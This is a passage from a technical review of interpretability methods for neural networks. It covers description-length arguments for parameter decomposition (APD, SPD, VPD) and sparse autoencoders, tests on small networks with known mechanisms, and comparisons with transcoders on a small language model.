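Suppose each part is active on a share $f$ of the inputs, and both are active together on a share $j$. As separate parts they cost, on average,

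$$2f(\log_2 C+\alpha)$$

bits per input. The merged part has rank two and is active whenever either of them was, which is on a share $2f-j$ of the inputs. It costs

$$(2f-j)(\log_2 C+2\alpha).$$

The merged part is cheaper when

$$\frac jf>\frac{2\alpha}{\log_2 C+2\alpha}.$$

The ratio $j/f$ is the probability that one part is active given that the other is. With 1,024 parts, an index takes 10 bits, and the thresholds are as follows.

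| $\alpha$, in bits | Merging pays if the parts coincide in more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% of uses |
| 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 495 | 99% |

The same network and data can therefore yield coarse or fine parts, depending on $\alpha$. In the derivation, $\alpha$ is the precision of an attribution, and the network does not determine how precisely someone needs to know it.

Holding $C$ fixed is a good approximation only when there are many parts. For the identity matrix with $\alpha=8$, it gives a threshold of 94%, but the exact threshold is 87.5% because merging the only two parts removes the need for an index.

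If the two parts are active on different shares of the inputs, $f$ becomes the average of those shares. If one part is active on 1% of inputs, always together with another that is active on 10%, the ratio is $0.01/0.055$, or 18%, so the formula keeps the parts separate at every nonzero $\alpha$ in the table. This seems right, since the common part is usually active without the rare one.

Merging two circuits that share a reading or writing direction never increases the description length, so VPD relies on its frequency penalty to separate them.

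### How VPD groups its subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues group VPD's subcomponents into larger components by applying nearly the same formula to a whole batch of texts. If there are $k$ groups, and the network needs group $i$ at $s_i$ positions, the cost of a grouping is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The search for a cheap grouping takes place after VPD has finished training:

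1. Round every causal importance to 1 if it is above 0.01 and to 0 otherwise.
2. Put each subcomponent in a group of its own.
3. For every pair of groups, calculate how much merging them would change the total cost.
4. Choose a pair at random, with the cheapest mergers most likely, and merge it. The five cheapest have a combined chance of about 63%.
5. Repeat until only one group is left, then go back to the stage at which further merging stopped lowering the cost.

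The random choice in step 4 keeps the search from getting stuck with a grouping that no single merger can improve.

A group counts as needed if any of its members is needed. This rule can overstate the need for a group whose members cancel each other, as $B$ and $R$ did in the faithfulness section.

Bushnaq and colleagues also give $\alpha$ a new meaning, based on two kinds of reader. A reader who wants explanations of a whole dataset receives all the groups once, then needs only the indices of the active groups at each position, at $\log_2 k$ bits each. A reader who wants to understand a single position receives the numbers in the active matrices, and the length of that message is proportional to the matrices' total rank. $\alpha$ is how much the researcher cares about the second reader's message relative to the first reader's.

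To choose $\alpha$, they start from the overlap at which two parts should merge. For two equally common rank-one parts that coincide in a share $p$ of their uses, merging lowers the cost if

$$\alpha<\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

This is the threshold derived above, solved for $\alpha$. With 10,000 groups, a researcher would set $\alpha$ to about 6.6 to merge parts that coincide at least half the time, or to about 60 to merge only those that coincide at least 90% of the time.

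Neither value is the actual number of bits needed to transmit a rank-one matrix. The 1,536 numbers in a rank-one piece of an attention matrix take 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. With $\alpha$ set to that figure, two parts would merge only if they coincided in more than 99.97% of their uses. In practice, then, the researcher chooses how much two parts must overlap before they merge and sets $\alpha$ accordingly.

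In large decompositions, the index term can favor merging very rare groups that have nothing to do with each other. Every merger leaves one fewer group to distinguish, which makes all the indices slightly shorter. With 10,000 groups, of which 205 are active at an average position, this saves about 0.03 bits per position. Merging two rank-one groups that never act together also adds $\alpha$ bits each time either of them is active. At $\alpha=10$, the merger shortens the description if each group is active at fewer than about 0.15% of positions. A code with shorter indices for common groups would remove this incentive for any $\alpha$ above 1.

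Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and their groups may not be the best available. They rarely used the groups in their analyses, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. The method also misses mechanisms whose pieces act at different positions in a text. For example, an induction head continues a repeated phrase by attending to its earlier occurrence. The pieces that form the query and those that form the matching key may never be needed at the same position, in which case grouping them would not lower the cost.

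### What the code leaves out

A commenter in an online discussion of APD questioned the rank term, because APD calculates a single attribution for each part, whatever its rank. Storing that number takes $\alpha$ bits, so an active part should take $\log_2 C+\alpha$ bits instead of $\log_2 C+\alpha R_c$. With this change, the shortest description would no longer divide even the identity matrix, because the whole matrix would take 8 bits and the axis split 9.

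A member of the APD team replied that the code is meant to record a separate attribution for each rank-one piece, and that APD in effect calculates these before adding them up. But the team member agreed that the argument was unsatisfying. A receiver who only wants to know which parts to switch on doesn't need the separate numbers, and the team had not yet found a task for which the receiver would need them. The commenter suggested adding the rank penalty as a separate simplicity criterion, which would make the theory somewhat less unified.

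VPD's account of the two receivers avoids this objection because the reader who studies one position receives the matrices but not their attributions. But the account then depends on the assumption that lower-rank matrices are easier to understand, which the code was supposed to justify.

Both formulas also omit the description length of the parts, which in Rissanen's scheme would belong to $L(H)$. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this in a footnote and argue that the receiver needs the full set of parts only once, so its length is negligible for a large enough dataset.

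The figures for their own decomposition support them. The 38,912 subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, over four times as many as the matrices they decompose. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 1.9 billion bits. Training covered 13 billion text positions, so describing the whole set takes only about 0.15 bits per position. Describing the 205 subcomponents active at an average position takes about 4,800 bits if 10,000 are in use and $\alpha$ is 10.

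The omission matters more when the set of parts can grow with the data. The lookup table from the faithfulness section, for example, would have a separate part for each of the 13 billion positions. Each part would need only one rank-one piece in each of the 24 matrices, because it has to produce the correct output for only one input vector per matrix.

| Bits per position, with $\alpha=10$ | VPD's decomposition | Lookup table |
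|---|---|---|
| Indices and ranks of the active parts | about 4,800 | about 274 |
| Share of the cost of storing all the parts | about 0.15 | about 885,000 |

The lookup table's description is far shorter than VPD's if storage of the parts is not counted, but nearly 200 times as long if it is. A complete two-part code counts this storage, so it would exclude the lookup table on length alone. If storage is left out, the ablation test has to exclude the table instead.

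The code also leaves out the rule for finding which parts an input needs. A receiver who is given a list of the active parts can do without the rule for that input, but needs one to apply the description to a new text. In VPD, a separate network predicts the causal importances from the original model's activations. According to the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, this network has about 539 million weights, eight times as many as the entire language model. It is a training tool, and a much smaller rule might do almost as well. Still, the decomposition gives a short description only to someone who already has the original network and some way of finding the active parts.

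### Sparse autoencoders as compression

The year before APD appeared, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who will accept a small error. The sender transmits the autoencoder's list of nonzero entries for each activation vector and, once only, the dictionary for turning the lists back into activations. As in VPD, the dictionary's cost doesn't grow with the number of vectors, so they concentrate on the lists. If a list has $L_0$ nonzero entries from a dictionary of $D$, and each value takes $B$ bits, its length is at most about

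$$L_0(B+\log_2 D).$$

This is APD's formula for rank-one parts, except that the value is the strength of a dictionary entry instead of the attribution of a part.

Sparser lists usually require a larger dictionary, which makes each index longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with GPT-2 activations at 7 bits per value.

| Representation | Nonzero values | Dictionary size | Bits per token, as published |
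|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 13,993 |

The last figure, 13,993, appears to be a slip. It is 7 times 1,999, the number of bits in an index into that dictionary, but the formula Ayonrinde and colleagues give adds the 7 bits, which makes the total about 2,006. With the corrected figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but the extreme dictionary's description is shorter than that of the raw activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the alternatives lose nothing.

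The size of the extreme dictionary matters more than the slip. A dictionary needs entries only for the activations that someone wants to send. For a billion activations with one entry each, an index takes about 30 bits and the formula gives 37 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the autoencoder. Counting the dictionary's own bits reverses the result, since each entry contains 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits at the same precision. The argument against memorising the data therefore depends again on the size of the dictionary, which the formula omits.

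They trained sparse autoencoders of different widths on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and kept those whose error on new images was about the same. They rounded the nonzero values to roughly 5 bits each, measured how often each value occurred, and calculated the average length of an efficient code for the rounded values.

The narrowest autoencoders used many entries per image, which looked like small fragments of digits. The widest used very few, many of which resembled complete digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an intermediate width, where the entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging because nothing in the calculation refers to strokes. But the result comes from a single small dataset, and the researchers judged by eye which entries were meaningful.

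Ayonrinde and colleagues also identify cases where the sparsest description is not the shortest. Suppose that two yes-or-no features, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can have one entry for each feature and use both entries when both features are present. Or it can split them into three entries that never act together: A alone, B alone, and both. A yes-or-no entry with probability $p$ takes

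$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. The table gives the results for two degrees of overlap.

| Inputs with both features | Active entries, two-entry version | Active entries, three-entry version | Bits, two-entry version | Bits, three-entry version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The three-entry version is sparser in both rows, but it gives a shorter description only in the second, where the features occur together often enough to justify a separate entry for the combination. Minimizing description length can therefore favor feature splitting but, unlike maximizing sparsity, does not always do so.

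Hierarchies are another such case. Suppose that 20% of inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. Separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" never act together, so an average of 0.2 entries are active and the description takes 0.938 bits. A hierarchical code records whether there is an animal and then, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This uses 0.3 active entries on average but takes 0.922 bits. A penalty on the number of active entries would never favor the hierarchy, although its description is always at least as short. The description-length formulas in APD and VPD don't allow for such a code, because they count a full index for every active part regardless of which other parts are active.

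Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement for interpretability beyond a short description, which they call independent additivity. It means that someone can understand each entry separately and then combine the explanations. Without it, a short description could be as unreadable as a compressed computer file. The requirement in parameter decomposition that unneeded parts make no difference has a similar aim, and neither of these requirements comes from counting bits.

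### Describing the weights or the computation

These codes describe different objects. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits needed to state a network's activations. Braun and colleagues count the bits needed to state which parts of the weights mattered on an input, and how much. Bushnaq and colleagues add the bits needed to describe the matrices a reader would have to inspect. None of the codes describes what the network's nonlinear functions do with the results.

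Suppose that two active rank-one parts pass on the numbers $p$ and $q$, each of which is 0 or 1. In one network they feed separate neurons, which output $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$. In another they feed the same neuron, which outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1)$ and so gives 1 only if both numbers are 1. When both are 1, each network needs both parts, and APD's formula gives $2(\log_2 C+\alpha)$ bits for each. But a reader can understand the separate neurons one at a time, whereas understanding the shared neuron requires knowing how the two parts combine.

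VPD's explanations of particular behaviours have the same gap. Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text. They point out that such a graph isn't enough to calculate the model's output, because it omits the functions that connect the subcomponents. Their early measurements suggest that subcomponents may interact at neurons more simply than in the worst case, but they consider this far from conclusive.

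They accept that minimising the description length of the weights used on an input is not the same as minimising the description length of the whole calculation, and they call the first "merely a proxy measure".

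## Tests on small networks whose mechanisms are known

A short description of a network could still be the wrong one, and no argument about description length can rule this out. The researchers who developed APD and SPD therefore tested these methods on networks small enough for a person to work out in advance. They trained or built each network, wrote down the parts they believed it contained, and then compared that list with the parts the method returned. How strong the evidence from a match is depends on where the list came from.

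### The networks and their answer keys

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the first, second, fourth, fifth and last networks in this table. Bushnaq and colleagues added the others when they tested SPD.

| Network | Task | Size of the narrow part | Expected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, small | Compress and rebuild 5 features | 2 dimensions | 5 |
| Superposition, larger | Compress and rebuild 40 features | 10 dimensions | 40 |
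| Superposition with an identity matrix | The same two tasks | 2 or 10 dimensions | 5 or 40, and the identity |
| Compressed computation | Compute 100 functions | 50 neurons in one layer | 100 |
| Cross-layer | Compute 100 functions | 25 neurons in each of two layers | 100, each in both layers |
| Deeper cross-layer | Compute 102 functions | 17 neurons in each of three layers | 102, each in all three layers |
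| Hand-built | Add up to 4 trigonometric functions | 40 neurons over two layers | 4 |

The expected numbers of parts for the three networks that compute 100 or 102 functions cover only the matrices leading into the neurons. There was disagreement about what to expect from the matrices leading out of the neurons.

Someone chose the weights of the hand-built network and the inserted identity matrix, so their answer keys are known by construction. The other answer keys come from reasoning about trained networks. For the superposition networks, Braun and colleagues used the columns of the compressing matrix $W$ as the answer key. They call the columns "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms because they sum to $W$, an input with one feature needs only one of them, and each has rank one.

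These three reasons are the faithfulness, minimality and simplicity criteria, applied by hand. If a method returns the columns, it has found a solution that people had already worked out from the same criteria. This is a real test of the training procedure, which could easily have failed, but a much weaker test of the criteria, because the expected answer already assumes them.

### Features in superposition

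In the superposition networks, each feature is present in 5% of inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1. To score a decomposition, the researchers compare each column $W_j$ with the same column of every part and keep the best match:

$$\text{direction score}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_c\,\cos\big(P_c^{(j)},\,W_j\big).$$

Here $P_c^{(j)}$ is column $j$ of part $c$, and the cosine is 1 if the two columns point the same way. A second score divides the length of the best-matching column by the length of $W_j$ and averages the ratios.

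| Network | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, APD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity | failed | 1.000 | failed | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity | failed | 1.000 | failed | 1.031 |

APD's parts point in almost exactly the right directions but are 7 to 11% too short. Since they still add up to $W$, the missing length must be in other parts. Braun and colleagues suspect this happens partly because the features interfere with each other, so each part learns a little of the other mechanisms to reproduce the noise in the network's output. SPD's parts have nearly the right length.

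Neither score measures whether the parts are separate. If a decomposition left $W$ whole, every column of its single part would match perfectly and both scores would be 1. The evidence that the parts are separate is in plots of the individual parts, which show one column each. The direction score is more informative with SPD, because all the columns of a rank-one part lie along one line and the pentagon network's five columns lie along five different lines. SPD started with 20 subcomponents on that network, of which five learned one column each and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

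Braun and colleagues call training APD on the five-feature network "very brittle". They had to calculate the attributions from APD's own parts instead of the original network, a change that didn't help anywhere else. Training was easier on the larger network, probably because features interfere less in ten dimensions than in two.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD failed on the inserted identity matrix. SPD split the 2 by 2 identity matrix into two pieces and the 10 by 10 one into ten. It had spare subcomponents but didn't use them to split either matrix further.

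### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

The compressed-computation network receives 100 numbers $x_i$ between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to return

$$y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for each one. A fixed random matrix first turns each feature into a direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The 50 neurons read from this space and add their results back into it, and the transpose of the same random matrix reads off the outputs. The term $x_i$ gets through without the neurons' help, so their job is to supply 100 ReLU functions. One neuron per function would leave half of the functions uncomputed. The trained network does better than that and spreads each function over several neurons.

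Braun and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes to each function by multiplying how strongly it reads the feature by how strongly it writes to the matching output. They gave APD 130 components because some always "die" in training, meaning that no input activates them. For each of the 100 functions, APD found a component that uses the same neurons as the original network.

The random ablations mentioned in the section on faithfulness removed half of the components at a time. A comparison test also removed the components responsible for the features in the input, and the error rose a lot. But in both tests the errors formed two clusters instead of one, because some components also helped compute a second function.

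Setting $k$ to either 1.28 or 1 led to errors. With $k=1.28$, an average batch has about 570 more selections than features, and APD used the extra selections to spread some functions over several components. When the researchers allowed only one component for each one-feature input, a noticeable minority of the functions were badly wrong. This happened less often with $k=1$, but about half of all batches then contain more features than selections, which helps to explain why APD put two whole functions into some components.

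SPD, which has no $k$, also found one piece per function in the matrix leading into the neurons, and the neurons' contributions closely matched those in the original network. But Bushnaq and colleagues gave it exactly 100 subcomponents for each matrix, so it couldn't have returned more than the expected number. Their comparison with APD also favours SPD somewhat. For APD, they measured contributions using one component's incoming and outgoing weights, so shrinkage in either lowers the result. For SPD, they combined one incoming subcomponent with the entire outgoing matrix, so only shrinkage in the incoming weights could lower it.

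### Functions spread over layers

In the cross-layer network, the neurons that compute a function are in two layers. APD started with 200 components and again found some that match individual functions and include neurons from both layers. It made more mistakes than on the single-layer network, and more of its components contained two functions.

SPD found pieces for all 100 functions in both layers, this time starting from 400 subcomponents per matrix, so the number of functions wasn't built into the setup. Its pieces tended to contribute slightly more than their counterparts in the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't understand why, but suggest that their settings may not have been the best. This didn't happen in the three-layer network, where SPD started from 500 subcomponents per matrix and found pieces for all 102 functions. APD had worked poorly on networks with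 more than two layers. SPD's results on both networks depended somewhat on the random numbers used to start training.

The hand-built network was one of the hardest cases for APD, even though there is no doubt about which of its weights belong together. Small changes to the settings had large effects, and Braun and colleagues describe the run they present as "cherry-picked" from many. Even in that run, some components contained weights where the original network has none. Braun and colleagues suspect that APD has more trouble with hand-built networks than with trained ones. If so, it does worst where the correct decomposition is most certain, but one small network is weak evidence for a general pattern.

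### An answer key that changed

Between the two papers, the researchers changed their view of the matrix leading *out* of the 50 neurons. The matrix could contain 100 mechanisms, each delivering one function's result, or it could be a single map of rank 50 that delivers everything the neurons produce. Braun and colleagues counted it as a success when APD split the matrix into about 100 parts. After SPD returned 50 pieces that act together, Bushnaq and colleagues decided that the single map was the right answer.

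They write that they were originally unsure which answer to expect. They now trust SPD's answer because SPD reproduces the network's computation more cleanly, its parts don't play secondary roles in computing other functions, and the result fits theoretical predictions that were unpublished at the time. These reasons are reasonable, but the outgoing matrix can't also count as a test that SPD passed, since SPD's result helped decide what the correct answer was.

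SPD could also split the outgoing matrix into roughly one piece per feature, much as APD had. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different importance penalties, feeding in one feature at a time at a strength of 0.75, and found this split when the penalty was high. They called it a poor decomposition because it had low importances and a high reconstruction error, the usual signs of an excessive penalty. A researcher could notice both signs without already knowing the network's mechanisms.

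The VPD paper attributes the splitting to the negative masks mentioned in the section on faithfulness. Minimality itself had seemed responsible, because favouring fewer active parts could have led the method to create narrower ones. SPD's importance predictor shrank values below zero to one hundredth of their raw size, so a raw value of −10 allowed masks as low as −0.1. The researchers had accepted this because a part with no effect on the output should tolerate being slightly reversed. But the definition of an unneeded part covers only multipliers from 0 to 1, so SPD was training on a different condition from the intended one.

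VPD keeps these values at zero and passes on only the training signal that would raise them again. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the splitting then "largely disappears", so most of the artefact came from how SPD implemented the criterion.

They also say that neither SPD nor VPD has shown feature splitting in any network they decomposed, including the small ones with known mechanisms. They test for splitting by supplying more subcomponents and counting how many the method uses. But the splitting in the SPD paper appeared at a higher penalty, and this test doesn't change the penalty.

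### Whether the network computes in superposition

A more basic objection is that the compressed-computation network may not do what its designers intended, which was to perform more computations than it has neurons. In theory, a network can do this by computation in superposition, but such a solution should depend heavily on sparse inputs, in which most features are absent.

Braun and colleagues suspected from the start that their network's solution might depend on sparsity less than expected. Their experiments to test this became more complicated than they had foreseen and were inconclusive. They chose the name "compressed computation" to avoid claiming that it was computation in superposition. Later in 2025, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a reanalysis, *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. Stefan Heimersheim,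 one of its four authors, had helped to develop APD.

The network's design suggests one way this could be true. The 100 random directions that represent the features aren't exactly perpendicular. If $e_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, then without any help from the neurons output $i$ is

$$x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(e_i\cdot e_j)\,x_j .$$

In 1,000 dimensions, the dot products are typically about 0.03 in size. The neurons can therefore reduce the error either by supplying the missing ReLU functions or by cancelling these stray terms. Cancelling them is a linear correction and requires no extra functions.

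The stray terms are small but numerous. Each feature is present in 1% of inputs, so the squared error from the stray terms, summed over all outputs, averages about 0.033 per input. Leaving 50 functions uncomputed causes an error of about 0.083. A network with one neuron for each of 50 functions and the same random directions would have both errors, and more than a quarter of the total would come from the stray terms. Another network could in principle have a lower error by cancelling some of the stray terms, without computing more than 50 functions.

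Some of Braun and colleagues' measurements support the opposite conclusion. The network treats all 100 features about equally, so it isn't ignoring half of the functions. For example, when feature 42 has a value of 1, its output is about 1.6. The target is 2, and the output would be near 1 if the neurons did nothing. They also found that, with 1,000 dimensions, most of the noise in the outputs comes from the neurons, not from the overlap between directions. The outputs have roughly the shape of a ReLU, but this is weaker evidence, because any layer of ReLU neurons without added constants gives two straight lines that meet at zero when only one feature is present.

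Bushnaq and colleagues refer readers to the reanalysis, without arguing against it, for "further discussion" of how the network may do its task. In the online exchange described in the section on minimality, a member of the SPD team agreed that the network was a weaker test than the team had hoped.

If the reanalysis is right, the decompositions are still accurate in that their parts use the same neurons as the network, to much the same degree, but they are no longer evidence that the methods can separate more computations than there are neurons. It is also concerning that both methods returned 100 neat parts for the incoming weights, as the designers expected, because the results would have looked just as reassuring whether or not the designers had understood their network. The superposition networks don't have this problem, but they mostly store features and compute very little with them.

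### Tuning towards the expected answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they hoped to find when they chose the settings. APD's settings varied widely between networks. The average number of features in this table is calculated from the data's design.

| Network | Average features per input | $k$ | Weight on minimality | Weight on simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 |
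| Superposition, 40 features | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Compressed computation | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 |
| Cross-layer, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 |
| Hand-built | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 5 | 5 |

No simple rule connects $k$ with the number of features. In two of the networks $k$ is 28% above the average, and in another it is half the average. Braun and colleagues say that many of the differences between settings are accidental and that more uniform settings would probably have worked as well. But they also report that the loss weights strongly affect the outcome, and that $k$ affects it less. Bushnaq and colleagues see $k$ as the greater problem and call it "hyper-sensitive".

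SPD needs less tuning. The weights on its two reconstruction losses stayed at 1 throughout, and the main setting to adjust was the strength of the importance penalty. The strength ranged from 0.003 for the smallest network to 0.000005 for the deepest, but the two values aren't directly comparable because the power $p$ in the penalty also changed.

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend using known mechanisms to choose the settings. In a language model, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors should have one mechanism per token, so a researcher can reject settings that fail to find this. If nothing is known about a model, they suggest inserting an identity matrix and checking that the method recovers it as a single component of high rank. This is sensible calibration, but once someone has used a mechanism to choose the settings, recovering that mechanism is no longer independent evidence for the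 method. Independent evidence would have to come from mechanisms that weren't used in the tuning.

The inserted identity matrix comes closest to such a test. Its correct decomposition is certain, and SPD used the same penalty strength and the same power $p$ with the matrix as without it, for both sizes of network. In each case it found the expected columns and the smallest possible number of identity pieces. So the criteria can lead to the parts that designers have good reason to expect, without new settings for every change to the network. The two methods disagreed on the matrix leading out of the 50 neurons, where the designers weren't sure what to expect.

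## Comparing rival decompositions of one language model

Researchers have no known correct decomposition of a trained language model to check against. They can still compare decompositions of the same model by measuring how much of its behaviour remains when they keep only the active parts, and how many parts that takes. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder in this way. Earlier work on smaller transformers had shown that a good score on such a test can be misleading.

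### SPD on small transformers

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs began with a task whose solution they knew. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on sequences that contain a special token twice, first at a random position and again at the end. The model must predict the token that followed the first occurrence. To do so, the first layer must mark that token as coming after the special one, and the second must find the marked token and copy it to the end.

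SPD's importance predictors use input from only one position at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", they could give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows. Christensen and Riggs therefore added a small attention network that lets the predictors use the rest of the text. With this change, SPD found one subcomponent in each of the query, key and value matrices except the second layer's value matrix, where it found 11. Christensen and Riggs think that matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy.

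The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but its attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably. The KL divergence between the two models' patterns was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. Two models can therefore match closely in their outputs and still differ internally.

They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". This produced 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, in the first layer's MLP (the part of a transformer layer that contains the neurons), responded only to the athletes' names. Suppressing the subcomponents for either athlete made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence.

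Processing two sentences uses very little of GPT-2, which brings minimality into conflict with faithfulness. Christensen and Riggs warn that training can create a new, smaller circuit in the pieces that the data don't use. Such a circuit would need fewer parts than the original but would reveal nothing about it. To discourage this, they added losses computed with only some of the layers replaced at a time.

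Vigouroux and Sharkey later tested what so little data leaves undetermined. They decomposed a 12-layer model for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", once using the prompts alone and once with ordinary text as a background. The prompts-only version reproduced the model's answers to the prompts, but ablating any of its pieces badly damaged predictions on ordinary text, a fault that reconstruction error on the prompts would not have revealed. In the version with background text, ablating the pieces specific to one prompt did almost no such damage.

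### How much of the model survives

Bushnaq and colleagues avoided this problem by decomposing their model on the same kind of general text they had trained it on, using about 52 billion tokens for training and about 13 billion for the decomposition. Of the 38,912 initial subcomponents, 9,972 stayed in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needs an average of 205 of these per position, but the number varies widely by layer. The second layer has 848 subcomponents in use and needs about 19 per position, while the fourth has 3,472 and needs 92.

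Bushnaq and colleagues measure how much performance the decomposed model retains by its cross-entropy loss on new text. This is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. They also report what fraction of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss. The third column below converts each loss to the geometric mean of $p$ over tokens.

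| Weights used at each position | Loss | Average probability of the right token | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All subcomponents, fully present | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
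| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

Every row except the first leaves out the Delta components, the part of the weights that the subcomponents miss. Leaving them out raises the loss by only 0.01, but this is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training compute, because a model improves very slowly towards the end of training. Small differences in loss therefore appear as large differences in the compute column.

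The loss is 2.84 with random masks and 2.94 when the unneeded subcomponents are removed completely, so together they still contribute something. Multiplying each subcomponent by its importance gives an even higher loss, since it also shrinks subcomponents that are partly needed. Raising the importance cut-off from 0 to 0.1 barely changes the loss, so subcomponents with very low importances contribute little.

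Few other researchers report recovered compute. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers between 8% and 27% when it decomposes the whole of a small research model. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency, which may not be true.

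### Three ways to count active parts

The main comparison covers only the MLP layers, because transcoders are hard to apply to attention. A per-layer transcoder replaces a single MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder has entries that read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of several. For each decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once with its active parts and measured how much the loss rose.

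They appeal to Occam's razor in preferring the decomposition that uses fewer parts for the same loss, "assuming the objects use a similar amount of computational machinery". The parts compared here don't meet that assumption. An entry in a per-layer transcoder has one vector that reads 768 numbers and one that writes 768, for a total of 1,536. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix connects 768 numbers with 3,072 neurons, so it contains 3,840. VPD also needs subcomponents from two matrices to reproduce one MLP, whereas a transcoder reproduces it in one step.

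Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count in three ways. The example below is calculated from the sizes of the parts and assumes 16 active parts per module for both methods. A module is one transcoder or one weight matrix.

| What is counted | Per-layer transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module | 16 | 16 |
| Active parts per MLP | 16 | 32 |
| Numbers in the active parts of one MLP | 24,576 | 122,880 |

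The two descriptions are equally short by the first count, but VPD's is twice as long by the second and five times as long by the third. The ranking of cross-layer transcoders also depends on which count is used. An entry that contributes to all four MLPs contains 3,840 numbers, as many as a VPD subcomponent, but it counts as a single part of a single module by the first count.

The word "active" also has two meanings here. A transcoder entry is active if its output isn't zero, while a VPD subcomponent is active if the network needs it, regardless of how strongly it responds to the input. The counts, like the description-length formulas, leave out the nonlinear functions, although each transcoder entry has a simple one of its own and VPD's subcomponents share the model's 3,072 neurons per layer.

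With each method trained in its usual way, VPD had a lower loss than both kinds of transcoder at the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting those parts. VPD's lead therefore doesn't depend on the choice of count, even though the counts favour different methods.

The result could still depend on training. The transcoders were trained on 500 million tokens, about one twenty-sixth as many as VPD, and more training might have improved them, though it is unclear by how much. The usual training objectives also differ. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD to preserve the model's final predictions, which is close to what the test measures, and the transcoders to reproduce each MLP's output. They acknowledge that this arguably makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the transcoders.

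### The same objective for both methods

They therefore trained new transcoders to preserve the final predictions, as VPD does. Someone who replaces several MLPs at once must also decide what the later replacements receive as input. Bushnaq and colleagues tried three arrangements:

- With clean inputs, every transcoder reads the activations of the original model.
- With propagated errors, each transcoder reads activations that already contain the mistakes of the transcoders before it.
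- With single replacement, only one MLP is replaced at a time.

They trained per-layer transcoders under each arrangement and then tested them under the others. The figures are increases in loss over the original model.

| Decomposition | Under the arrangement used in training | Under another arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with propagated errors |
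| Transcoders trained with propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, with clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained by single replacement | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's row gives the same range twice because its training doesn't correspond to any one of the arrangements. VPD loses its lead when the transcoders are tested as they were trained. With 16 active entries per layer and clean inputs, for example, the transcoders raise the loss by about 0.23 and VPD by about 0.42. But when errors propagate, the same kind of transcoder typically raises the loss by about 3, which divides the average probability of the right token by about 20.

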